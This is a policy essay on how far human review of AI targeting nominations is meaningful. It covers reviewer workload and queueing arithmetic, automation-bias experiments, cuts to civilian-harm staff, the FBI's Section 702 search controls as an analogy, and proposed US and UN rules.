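Armed forces usually answer worries about targeting software by saying that a person approves every target. HCSS notes that this assurance leads people to treat the software's errors as minor, because they presume a human will correct them. Whether anyone corrects them depends on what the check involves and how many cases each reviewer gets. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

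### What a reviewer has to find out

Suppose the farmhouse from the intercepted call comes up for review as a suspected arms store. The reviewer has to establish that the building on the screen is the one the caller meant. Nobody correctly identified the building in the case of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The reviewer also has to check that the farmhouse is still an arms store, because a building's use can change, as it did with the school in Minab that had once been part of a naval base. Then someone has to find out who is inside or nearby tonight.

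The reviewer should then ask whether the attack is proportionate. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the store. Finally, the reviewer should ask whether a smaller bomb, a raid or a few hours' wait would achieve the same thing with less harm. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, sorts such questions into three legal decisions: whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions are effective.

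Some of a reviewer's findings about a target go out of date faster than others. A structure identified as a bridge will still be one next month, but a family can return home while an aircraft is being loaded. A reviewer who approves a strike on a farmhouse in the morning may know what the building is but not who will be there that night. Part of the review therefore has to happen shortly before the strike, when staff have the least time.

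More time to review intelligence doesn't guarantee a better answer. On 29 August 2021, an American drone in Kabul struck a white Toyota that supposedly carried a bomb, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. According to *Out of three or four in a room*, a military investigation suggested that staff had misread the intelligence, which included eight hours of drone video. Longer review helps most when it brings in evidence that could contradict the first interpretation.

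Even a faultless review of each target would not limit the number of targets. The law of war permits attacks on military objectives but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back, sometimes only because they could not attack everything. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that software weakens this restraint by identifying far more lawful targets. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theoretical and says nobody yet knows whether armies without such software would destroy much less.

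### Seventy people or three

Suppose a headquarters receives 5,000 target nominations a day, the number Maven can reportedly process, and one person reviews each nomination.

| Time per nomination | Hours of review a day | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 28 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | about 833 | 70 |
| 30 minutes | 2,500 | 209 |
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 417 |

The real numbers would be higher, because this calculation leaves out meals and days off. If reviewers worked five days in seven, the headquarters would need 98 people instead of 70, and a separate ten-minute check by a lawyer would double that. Ten minutes is also short for the work described above. In Gaza, Israeli officers' most careful checks of who was in a building could take more than an hour.

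However, a force needs to carefully review only the targets it is going to strike. American forces struck about 440 targets a day in Iran after the first day. Seventy people working 12-hour shifts could spend nearly two hours on each target. A military that had trained enough reviewers beforehand could therefore probably have reviewed every strike carefully, even at that pace.

This arrangement gives the software more influence, since its ranking would largely determine which 440 nominations people examine. The other 4,560 would stay on the list and get older. If commanders later wanted targets quickly, they might treat those entries as ready to strike because they had been in an official database for months.

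### Waiting for a decision

The staffing figures assume that work arrives evenly, but nominations come in bursts. The simplest standard model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order. Cases arrive independently at random, review times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), and no case leaves before the reviewer decides it. The average time from arrival to decision is then

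W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the average number that arrive. Suppose the reviewer can handle six.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 200 minutes |
| 6 | 100% | no limit |

In the last row, the backlog tends to grow for as long as cases arrive at an average of six an hour, even though the reviewer can handle six an hour. This is because if only four cases arrive in one hour, the reviewer spends part of it idle and can't use that time on the eight that arrive in the next.

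A larger office can decide cases faster even when its reviewers are just as busy. Under the same assumptions, ten reviewers who share one queue of 54 cases an hour are also busy 90 percent of the time, but a decision takes only about 17 minutes on average, including the wait. Sharing a queue does not help once cases arrive faster than the whole office can handle them. Software that releases several hundred cases at once would cause longer delays than the model predicts.

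Commanders at a busy headquarters would be tempted to shorten reviews, because in the model a small cut saves a lot of time. With 5.4 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from ten minutes to eight lowers the average time to a decision from 100 minutes to 29. The loss is harder for a commander to see than the gain in speed, since the reviewer might have used those two minutes to open a recent satellite picture.

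### A more accurate list with more mistakes

The number of wrong targets that get through review is

errors = N × p × (1 − d)

where N is the number of nominations, p is the share that are wrong and d is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. The table compares a small, carefully checked list with a large one that comes from better software but gets a hurried review. The figures are invented, and they assume that reviewers never reject a correct nomination.

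| | Small list | Large list |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 100 | 5,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 10 (10%) | 100 (2%) |
| Caught in review | 8 (80%) | 30 (30%) |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 70 |
| Wrong share of approved targets | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The number of wrong targets on the approved list has risen from two to 70 under the new system, even though both the nominations and the approved list have become more accurate. To keep the number at two, reviewers would have to catch 98 of the 100 wrong nominations. If the force struck 440 approved targets chosen at random, about six strikes would be mistakes.

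Part of the fall in the catch rate comes from haste. Part may also come from the better software, because reviewers who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the invented example, the software's error rate falls by four-fifths, but the chance that a nomination is both wrong and approved falls only from 2 percent to 1.4 percent.

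### Do people trust the machine too much?

Critics of targeting software often assume that its users have automation bias, which leads them to approve wrong targets. Psychologists have also documented algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice more than the same advice from a person. Reviewers with this tendency dismiss good warnings as well as good nominations.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Some features were hidden, and participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer.

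People with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to follow the AI's suggestions, changing their answers after 25 percent of them. The rate was about 20 percent among people with the least background and 16 percent among those with the most. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these percentages are not error rates. The survey dates from 2022, when most people had much less experience with AI.

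Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They calculated error rates from only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all AI-advised rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
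| Followed wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all AI-advised rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The middle row is the most relevant to review because it gives the chance that a person adopts an error when the machine makes one. For cadets it was about one in 12, less than half the rate for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had extensive testing and training (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was still in training (4.6 percent).

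The figures for rejected advice probably overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so cadets would have received advice in about 524 easier rounds. The reported count for cadets is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the first answer and there was nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

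The comparison doesn't show that West Point's training made the difference, because the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public, and took the survey three years later. Still, the result is evidence that not everyone shown an AI recommendation will simply accept it.

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting decisions in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike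 would cause a lot of collateral damage.

The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. Its large military sample and realistic interface still make it the best evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to targeting software simply because it is software.

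The study's comparison of an AI source with a human one shows which people trust more, but people could approve strikes too readily with either. Making users as willing to trust the software as a human officer is an improvement only if the explanation that does so also helps them spot wrong nominations. An army in a hurry might welcome such explanations mainly because they increase approvals.

In an Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips each and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports that neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly.

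Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. More importantly, the trainees could see whether someone held a rifle or a camera. An officer reviewing a suspected militant can't see whether that person belongs to an armed group, and has to rely on a file that software may have helped compile.

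### Ten decisions or two thousand

None of these experiments tested people who make hundreds of decisions in a shift. The cadets judged ten aircraft, and the typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes. In a 12-hour shift, a reviewer could decide 72 cases at ten minutes each, or 2,160 at 20 seconds each. If 2 percent of the 2,160 were wrong, the reviewer would have to notice about 43 errors scattered through the shift, probably with a queue waiting and a superior asking for more.

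Participants in the aircraft experiments also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice. A reviewer of machine nominations normally sees the machine's answer first, which makes it harder to form an independent view. If a participant and the AI made the same mistake, the experiments did not count it as automation bias, because the participant had no reason to switch. The experiments also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

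*Bias in the Loop* describes a civilian experiment closer to routine checking. Its 2,784 participants checked AI-extracted figures against tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and accepted each figure or flagged it as incorrect. A military could adapt this design by planting known errors among a day's practice nominations and comparing how many of the errors reviewers catch in the first hour and in the eleventh. That would replace the guessed value of d in the error calculation above with a measured one.

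Until then, the evidence on long use is mostly anecdotal. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the army targeter who came to click "accept" on one suggestion after another had little indication of why the machine had flagged each target. Like the participants in the Israeli experiments, the targeter had started out sceptical. Algorithm aversion may be common at first and wear off after a few weeks of good suggestions. If so, short experiments would miss the change.

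One operator isn't enough to establish that pattern, and repeated acceptance might have been reasonable if the suggestions were good. It matters more whether the targeter would have noticed a bad one. Manson thinks people are losing the ability to cross-check because the process moves so fast. The code reviewers in a study by He and colleagues also approved more changes without comment over time.

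An organisation can also defer to a machine when none of its members is biased towards it. Kahn and colleagues warn that an organisation's standard procedure could be to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They think early reports that people spent only seconds checking Lavender's names are probably incorrect, and they attribute Israel's use of the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, better training for the people checking the names would not have corrected the main fault, because commanders had already decided how much certainty was enough.

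### Fewer people to protect civilians

Governments decide how many reviewers they employ, and the United States has recently cut staff whose work includes warning of danger to civilians. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The DoW Inspector General (2026), who oversees what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, found that the department had hired dedicated staff, issued policies and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but had not fully implemented any of the plan's objectives by the end of September 2025. The causes the inspector general identified included hiring delays, missed deadlines and weak guidance, so cuts don't explain all of the shortfall.

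The cuts were still large. The Intercept (2026) cites a report that the centre shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year and scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), cites reporting that he cut civilian-harm staff at the military's combatant commands "by more than 90 percent". Crow and Warren, two members of Congress, quote the inspector general's finding that civilian-harm staff had left their positions across the department.

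Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk to a third of its earlier size, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an investigation by The Economist. The largest staff reductions were among planners and people inside the strike cells, who were supposed to warn when changes on the ground had made a target dangerous to hit. These figures count different groups of people, but all show a large reduction before or during the war in Iran.

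Defense One (2026) reports that Democratic senators and humanitarian groups have asked whether the cuts contributed to the strike on the Minab school. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to answer ProPublica's questions about the senators' letter and said the department would respond directly to Congress. Nobody has shown publicly that a larger team would have examined the school, and larger staffs missed the embassy error in 1999. But these people did the kind of work that could reveal that a former military building now had a playground.

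The cuts also made review more of a bottleneck, because the Pentagon lost specialists in civilian harm during 2025 while it was expanding its use of Maven. Commanders and lawyers still reviewed targets, so total review capacity may have fallen less than the number of specialists did. But if the number of strikes does not fall when such staff leave, the remaining reviewers must be doing more work or checking less.

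### Letting software do some of the checking

AI could take over part of the search for errors. Palantir sells a program, Target Workbench, with optional AI that scans data for signs of civilians near a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes Palantir engineer Esteban Burgos-Herrera as saying the AI can track civilians passing through an area whom users might otherwise miss. The user confirms or rejects each detection, and the data can then go into the collateral damage assessment. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre is also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments, according to The Intercept.

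A checking program could greatly reduce the number of errors that get through review. Suppose it screens the same 5,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and flags 90 of the errors along with 5 percent of the correct nominations. People then have 335 cases to examine. At half an hour each, that takes 14 people on 12-hour shifts. If they recognise 80 percent of the flagged errors, 28 wrong targets remain, compared with 70 after the hurried human review.

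This result depends on the checking program having information that the nominating software lacked. If both use the same outdated database, the checking program might flag only 30 of the 100 errors. People would still spend most of their time dismissing false alarms, and 76 wrong targets would remain, slightly more than before. The reviewers might also feel safer, because two programs and a person would have checked every case.

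Someone would therefore have to check the nominations that the program did not flag. A random sample of 200 of these would contain, on average, fewer than one error if the program was good and about three if it was poor. Nine people could review the sample in a day at half an hour per nomination, and after a week of this they would have a fair idea of which kind of program they had. They could not tell from the number of flagged cases alone, since the good program flags 335 and the poor one 275.

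Such a tool can also mislead users when it misses civilians. If the software usually marks them, a tired user may assume an unmarked house is empty, although the family inside may have turned off their phones. A headquarters would also need to record which civilian detections its users reject and later review some of those decisions, because a user under pressure to approve targets has a reason to dismiss a warning.

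A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This check would help if the source were a recent photograph or someone who had visited the building. But an old entry in an intelligence database could also count as a non-AI source, and such an entry labelled the Minab school a military target.

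## Rules and costs that could limit the expansion

Better review would stop some wrong strikes, but it would not resolve Shereshevsky's concern about the number of lawful strikes. Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Shereshevsky argue that the law of war relies on a principle of restraint, under which armed forces do less than the rules allow. They think targeting software can erode that restraint without anyone breaking a rule.

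### Below the legal ceiling

Suppose an enemy has 1,000 objects that a force may lawfully attack, and the force's analysts can identify 100 of them in a year. The force will attack far fewer than the law allows, even if its commanders want to attack more. If software instead identifies 50 a day, the rate Shereshevsky uses as an illustration, the force will have the whole list in 20 days. After that, only a shortage of weapons or a decision to hold back would keep it from attacking everything the law allows. Shereshevsky worries most about wars between bitter enemies, in which moral and practical reasons for holding back carry less weight.

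The rule on proportionality does little to limit the expansion because commanders apply it to one attack at a time. If a target is valuable enough, an attack expected to kill two civilians may be lawful. A thousand such attacks may be lawful too, since the test does not get stricter as the number of attacks rises.

Shany and Shereshevsky therefore suggest a stricter test for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. One version would presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets, though Shereshevsky admits that "high value" would be hard to define. The stricter test could also backfire by giving defenders a reason to put more of their soldiers and equipment among civilians.

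The war in Gaza suggests two further difficulties with a threshold. The threshold depends on an estimate of who is in the building, which the Israeli model based on phone use could get badly wrong. A threshold for each strike also does not limit the total number of deaths. With a limit of five civilian deaths a strike, 100 strikes could kill 500 civilians and 1,000 strikes could kill 5,000.

Restricting strikes to high-value targets would limit the total number more. It would have ruled out bombing junior fighters at home, the strikes for which Israel's software probably mattered most. But commanders could gradually widen the definition of high-value, much as night raids in Afghanistan moved from senior leaders to mid-level fighters.

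A shortage of identified targets does not always hold a force back. An air force can destroy a district without identifying individual targets, and in Iran something other than analysis limited the pace of the campaign after the first day. Shany and Shereshevsky's concern applies best to a force that has plenty of munitions, faces an enemy with many lawful targets, and has commanders who want to hit all of them.

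### The FBI's searches for Americans

Governments could also make each additional action take more effort without changing the law of war. No military has published a trial of this with air strikes, but the FBI has in effect run one with searches of intercepted messages.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. When an American emails one of those foreigners, the agencies can collect that message too. FBI staff can then search their share of the data for an American's name, phone number or email address. They can also run a "batch job", which is many searches at once with a single justification.

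In June 2021 the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 or more searches. That summer it also changed its search system, which had searched Section 702 data along with other databases by default, so that users had to choose to include that data. The FBI tightened the rules again in 2023, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, except in emergencies.

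The table shows how many different search terms linked to Americans the FBI used in each 12-month period. The first three figures come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) report for 2022, and the last three from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

| Year to the end of November | Search terms | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | none listed |
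| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Lawyers approve large batches; new default setting |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Extra approval for sensitive searches, such as those about journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Written reason before each search; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Advance approval for every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | none listed |

The fall from almost three million to 57,094 exaggerates the effect of the rules because 2021 was an unusual year. In its first half, the FBI ran about 1.9 million searches connected with possible victims of one foreign hacking campaign. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of a federal privacy watchdog, attributes these batch searches to a single user. Compared with 2020, which is a better baseline, the number of terms was 93 percent lower in 2023 and 99 percent lower in 2025.

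The counting method also changed. ODNI's original total for 2021, 3,394,053, included repeat searches for the same term. ODNI later recalculated the figures for 2020 and 2021 without duplicates, so the totals in the table are comparable. PCLOB, however, reports a drop from 3,171,012 searches in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second. Those two numbers add up to the old total, so they include duplicates. Without the 1.9 million searches about the hacking campaign, the drop would be about 82 percent instead of 93.

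All these figures still overstate the number of searches for Americans, because the FBI counts every search in a batch as a search for an American if a single term in the batch concerns one. Discouraging large batches therefore lowers the published number by more than it lowers the number of searches that actually concern Americans.

Other explanations for the fall are weaker. The FBI receives material on only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, but ODNI's figures imply that this group grew from roughly 8,000 targets in early 2023 to about 10,600 in 2025, so the FBI did not have less data to search. The searches also did not simply move to other agencies. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used about 4,000 more terms in 2024 than in 2023, while the FBI used over 51,000 fewer.

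The first changes probably worked mostly by preventing accidental searches. According to PCLOB, the old default had led many staff to search the Section 702 data inadvertently. The later changes made deliberate searches more laborious. The Justice Department suggested to PCLOB that the long form, the wait for a lawyer, constant audits, and fear of punishment for simple mistakes discouraged staff from searching. Nobody has systematically studied how much each of these mattered.

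PCLOB takes seriously the concern that staff who avoid a search because of the paperwork might miss a threat. The department also had anecdotal evidence that some staff were reading through the data by hand instead of searching it. That would waste their time without necessarily protecting anyone's privacy.

Having fewer searches made much closer oversight possible. The FBI's internal audit team has seven people and now checks every search for an American. Each auditor has about 20 search terms to check per week at the 2025 level, and would have had more than 8,000 at the 2021 level.

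The rules may be losing some of their effect. The number of search terms rose by 34 percent in 2025, and searches run in batches rose from 673 to 3,486. The FBI thought this might be because its staff had become more familiar with the procedure, but it also cited more operational activity and more court cases in which it had to look for evidence to disclose. The rules also did not limit collection. ODNI's estimate of the number of foreign targets under Section 702 rose from 202,723 in 2020 to 349,823 in 2025.

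The FBI is an imperfect guide to what would happen in a war. Waiting an hour for a lawyer usually just delays an agent's work, but a soldier who waits may lose the target or be killed. The law's emergency exception covers threats to life. The FBI did not use it for any batch job in 2025, but a commander in a war could claim it for almost any strike. An outside court also reviews the FBI's compliance every year, and no such court reviews air strikes. Finally, FBI staff had little reason to run more searches than they needed, while Israeli intelligence officers had superiors shouting at them for more targets.

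The change of default may still be worth copying. A targeting platform could hide its lower-ranked candidates unless a user asked to see them. That would delay an urgent strike very little, and staff would have to decide to go further down the list instead of continuing to scroll.

### Six limits on data, targets and review

Other limits would apply at particular steps between collection and a strike. Each has a weakness that a force in a hurry could exploit.

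| Limit | What it restricts | How a force could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of collected data | The archive of calls, records and video | Copy the data to an ally, or train a model on it first |
| Expiry dates on target data | The target bank | Renew entries without looking at anything new |
| Cap on nominations per reviewer | The number of approvals | Appoint untrained reviewers, or put several people in one nomination |
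| Minimum review time | The speed of each approval | Leave the file open until the time is up |
| Second review for homes and schools | Strikes in which an error would be especially harmful | Record the building as something else |
| Logs open to inspectors | Nothing directly | Leave out what the software contributed |

Of these, only deletion would directly reduce what an agency holds. The size of an archive is the amount collected each day multiplied by the number of days the agency keeps it. If Unit 8200 had collected a million calls an hour, the figure in its slogan, it would have held 720 million calls by keeping each one for 30 days, or 168 million by keeping each one for a week.

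Intelligence officers would answer that they can't know in advance which records they will need. The NSA found one Iraqi suspect only because it had records of his wife's phone. But an agency can check how old the useful records were in its past successes. If few were more than two weeks old, deleting most records at that age would lose little, and the agency could keep records longer for people already linked to a suspect.

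The same multiplication applies to a target bank with expiry dates. If staff can recheck 20 entries a day and each check is valid for a year, the bank can hold at most 7,300 current targets. A headquarters that wanted more would have to assign more people to check them. The Minab school had been separate from the naval base for about ten years, so almost any expiry date would have required staff to recheck the building or stop treating it as a current target.

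Planners might fear that a war would begin just after thousands of good targets had expired. To reduce that risk, a force could spread expiry dates over the year and give bridges a longer period than buildings whose use can easily change. It could also keep expired entries on file, marked unusable until someone had compared them with a recent picture.

A cap on nominations per reviewer would stop a commander from getting more targets reviewed by accepting shallower checks. If the cap were 24 per 12-hour shift, reviewers would have half an hour for each nomination, and 20 reviewers could approve at most 480 targets a day. Commanders would object that an enemy without a cap could strike faster. But American forces in Iran struck about 440 targets a day after the first day, so a limit of 480 would hardly have slowed them, and staff could have reviewed most of the first day's targets before the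 war.

If the people under pressure to strike can also lift a cap, they may do so just when it begins to restrict them. The Israeli high command set a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes in Gaza could endanger, then dropped it after two days.

A minimum review time is harder to defend for targets that move, because a missile launcher may drive away or fire before ten minutes have passed. The rule could exempt attacks on weapons about to be used, provided that someone examined each exemption afterwards. Urgency is a much weaker reason to shorten the review of a building that has been in the target bank for months.

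International humanitarian law already requires attackers to take precautions to verify their targets, and Wolf applies this duty to decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for these checks cannot cite lack of time as an excuse for not making them. On that view, a minimum review time would set a measurable standard for an existing duty. But it could not make a tired officer pay attention, so a force would still need to test whether reviewers catch known errors.

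A second review before strikes on homes and schools would add work only where a mistake is likely to kill families or children. It would have most affected Israel's bombing of junior suspects at home. Commanders would point out, as Shereshevsky does about stricter proportionality rules, that an enemy may respond by moving into protected buildings. But a second review delays a strike without forbidding it, so the enemy would gain less from hiding there than it would under a ban.

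The more serious weakness is that someone has to know the building is a school. A rule that relied on the American target database would not have triggered a second review at Minab, so the trigger would have to come from another source, such as a public map or a recent satellite image.

Logs would help enforce the other limits. A useful log would record which software suggested a target, what the reviewer opened, how long the review took and whether the reviewer changed anything. Militaries would worry about exposing their sources, but this is manageable because inspectors can hold security clearances and examine the logs in secret. Militaries would also worry that officers would hesitate because every click might later count against them. The FBI's experience suggests that this problem is real. Inspectors could reduce it by treating clerical slips differently from decisions to ignore a warning.

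In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the British campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. They also want the rules to give people a right to refuse the use of their personal data for this purpose. A halt would prevent the extra target nominations that AI produces instead of trying to manage them, and it would still allow software that only looks for civilians near a target.

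Governments would be reluctant to give up such tools while their rivals kept them, especially because outsiders could not easily tell whether a person or a program had identified a target. A right to refuse would also be difficult to exercise. A resident of Gaza could not realistically file an objection with the Israeli military, so the right would have to take the form of a general ban on certain kinds of data.

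### American rules

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces use them.

These reviews mostly don't cover decision-support systems. Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it finds and ranks possible targets but an operator selects which to engage, and such weapons generally don't need the senior review. A planning platform such as the Maven Smart System is not itself a weapon. The directive also sets no limit on how many targets software may suggest or how quickly a person may approve them.

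In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. One of the strategy's leading projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also orders officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts, the condition that Anthropic refused. Under such a clause, any limits stricter than the law have to come from commanders or from other rules.

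A July 2026 House bill would require a non-AI source for each AI-generated target. This would add work to every nomination, much as the FBI's forms did to every search, so it might reduce the number of nominations as well as catch errors. The size of any reduction would depend on whether the second source took an hour to find or a few seconds. Congress could also ask for the kind of yearly count it now requires for the FBI's searches. If the Pentagon had to report how many strikes began with a software recommendation, outsiders could at least see whether the number was rising.

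### The United Nations decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) previewed a meeting from 16 to 20 November on what could become the basis of an international instrument. On 21 November the governments agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

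The decision probably does not cover decision-support systems, because it concerns lethal autonomous weapons. The negotiators' working definition limits these to systems that can identify or select a target and then engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. Software that nominates 5,000 targets for an officer to approve falls outside that definition, even if the officer spends 20 seconds on each. The experts could widen the definition, but governments that already use such software would have a reason to object.

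Governments also discuss military AI more broadly in informal exchanges under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch has used that process to warn that decision-support systems can weaken the judgement of the people who must apply the law. The exchanges cover such systems but are not treaty negotiations.
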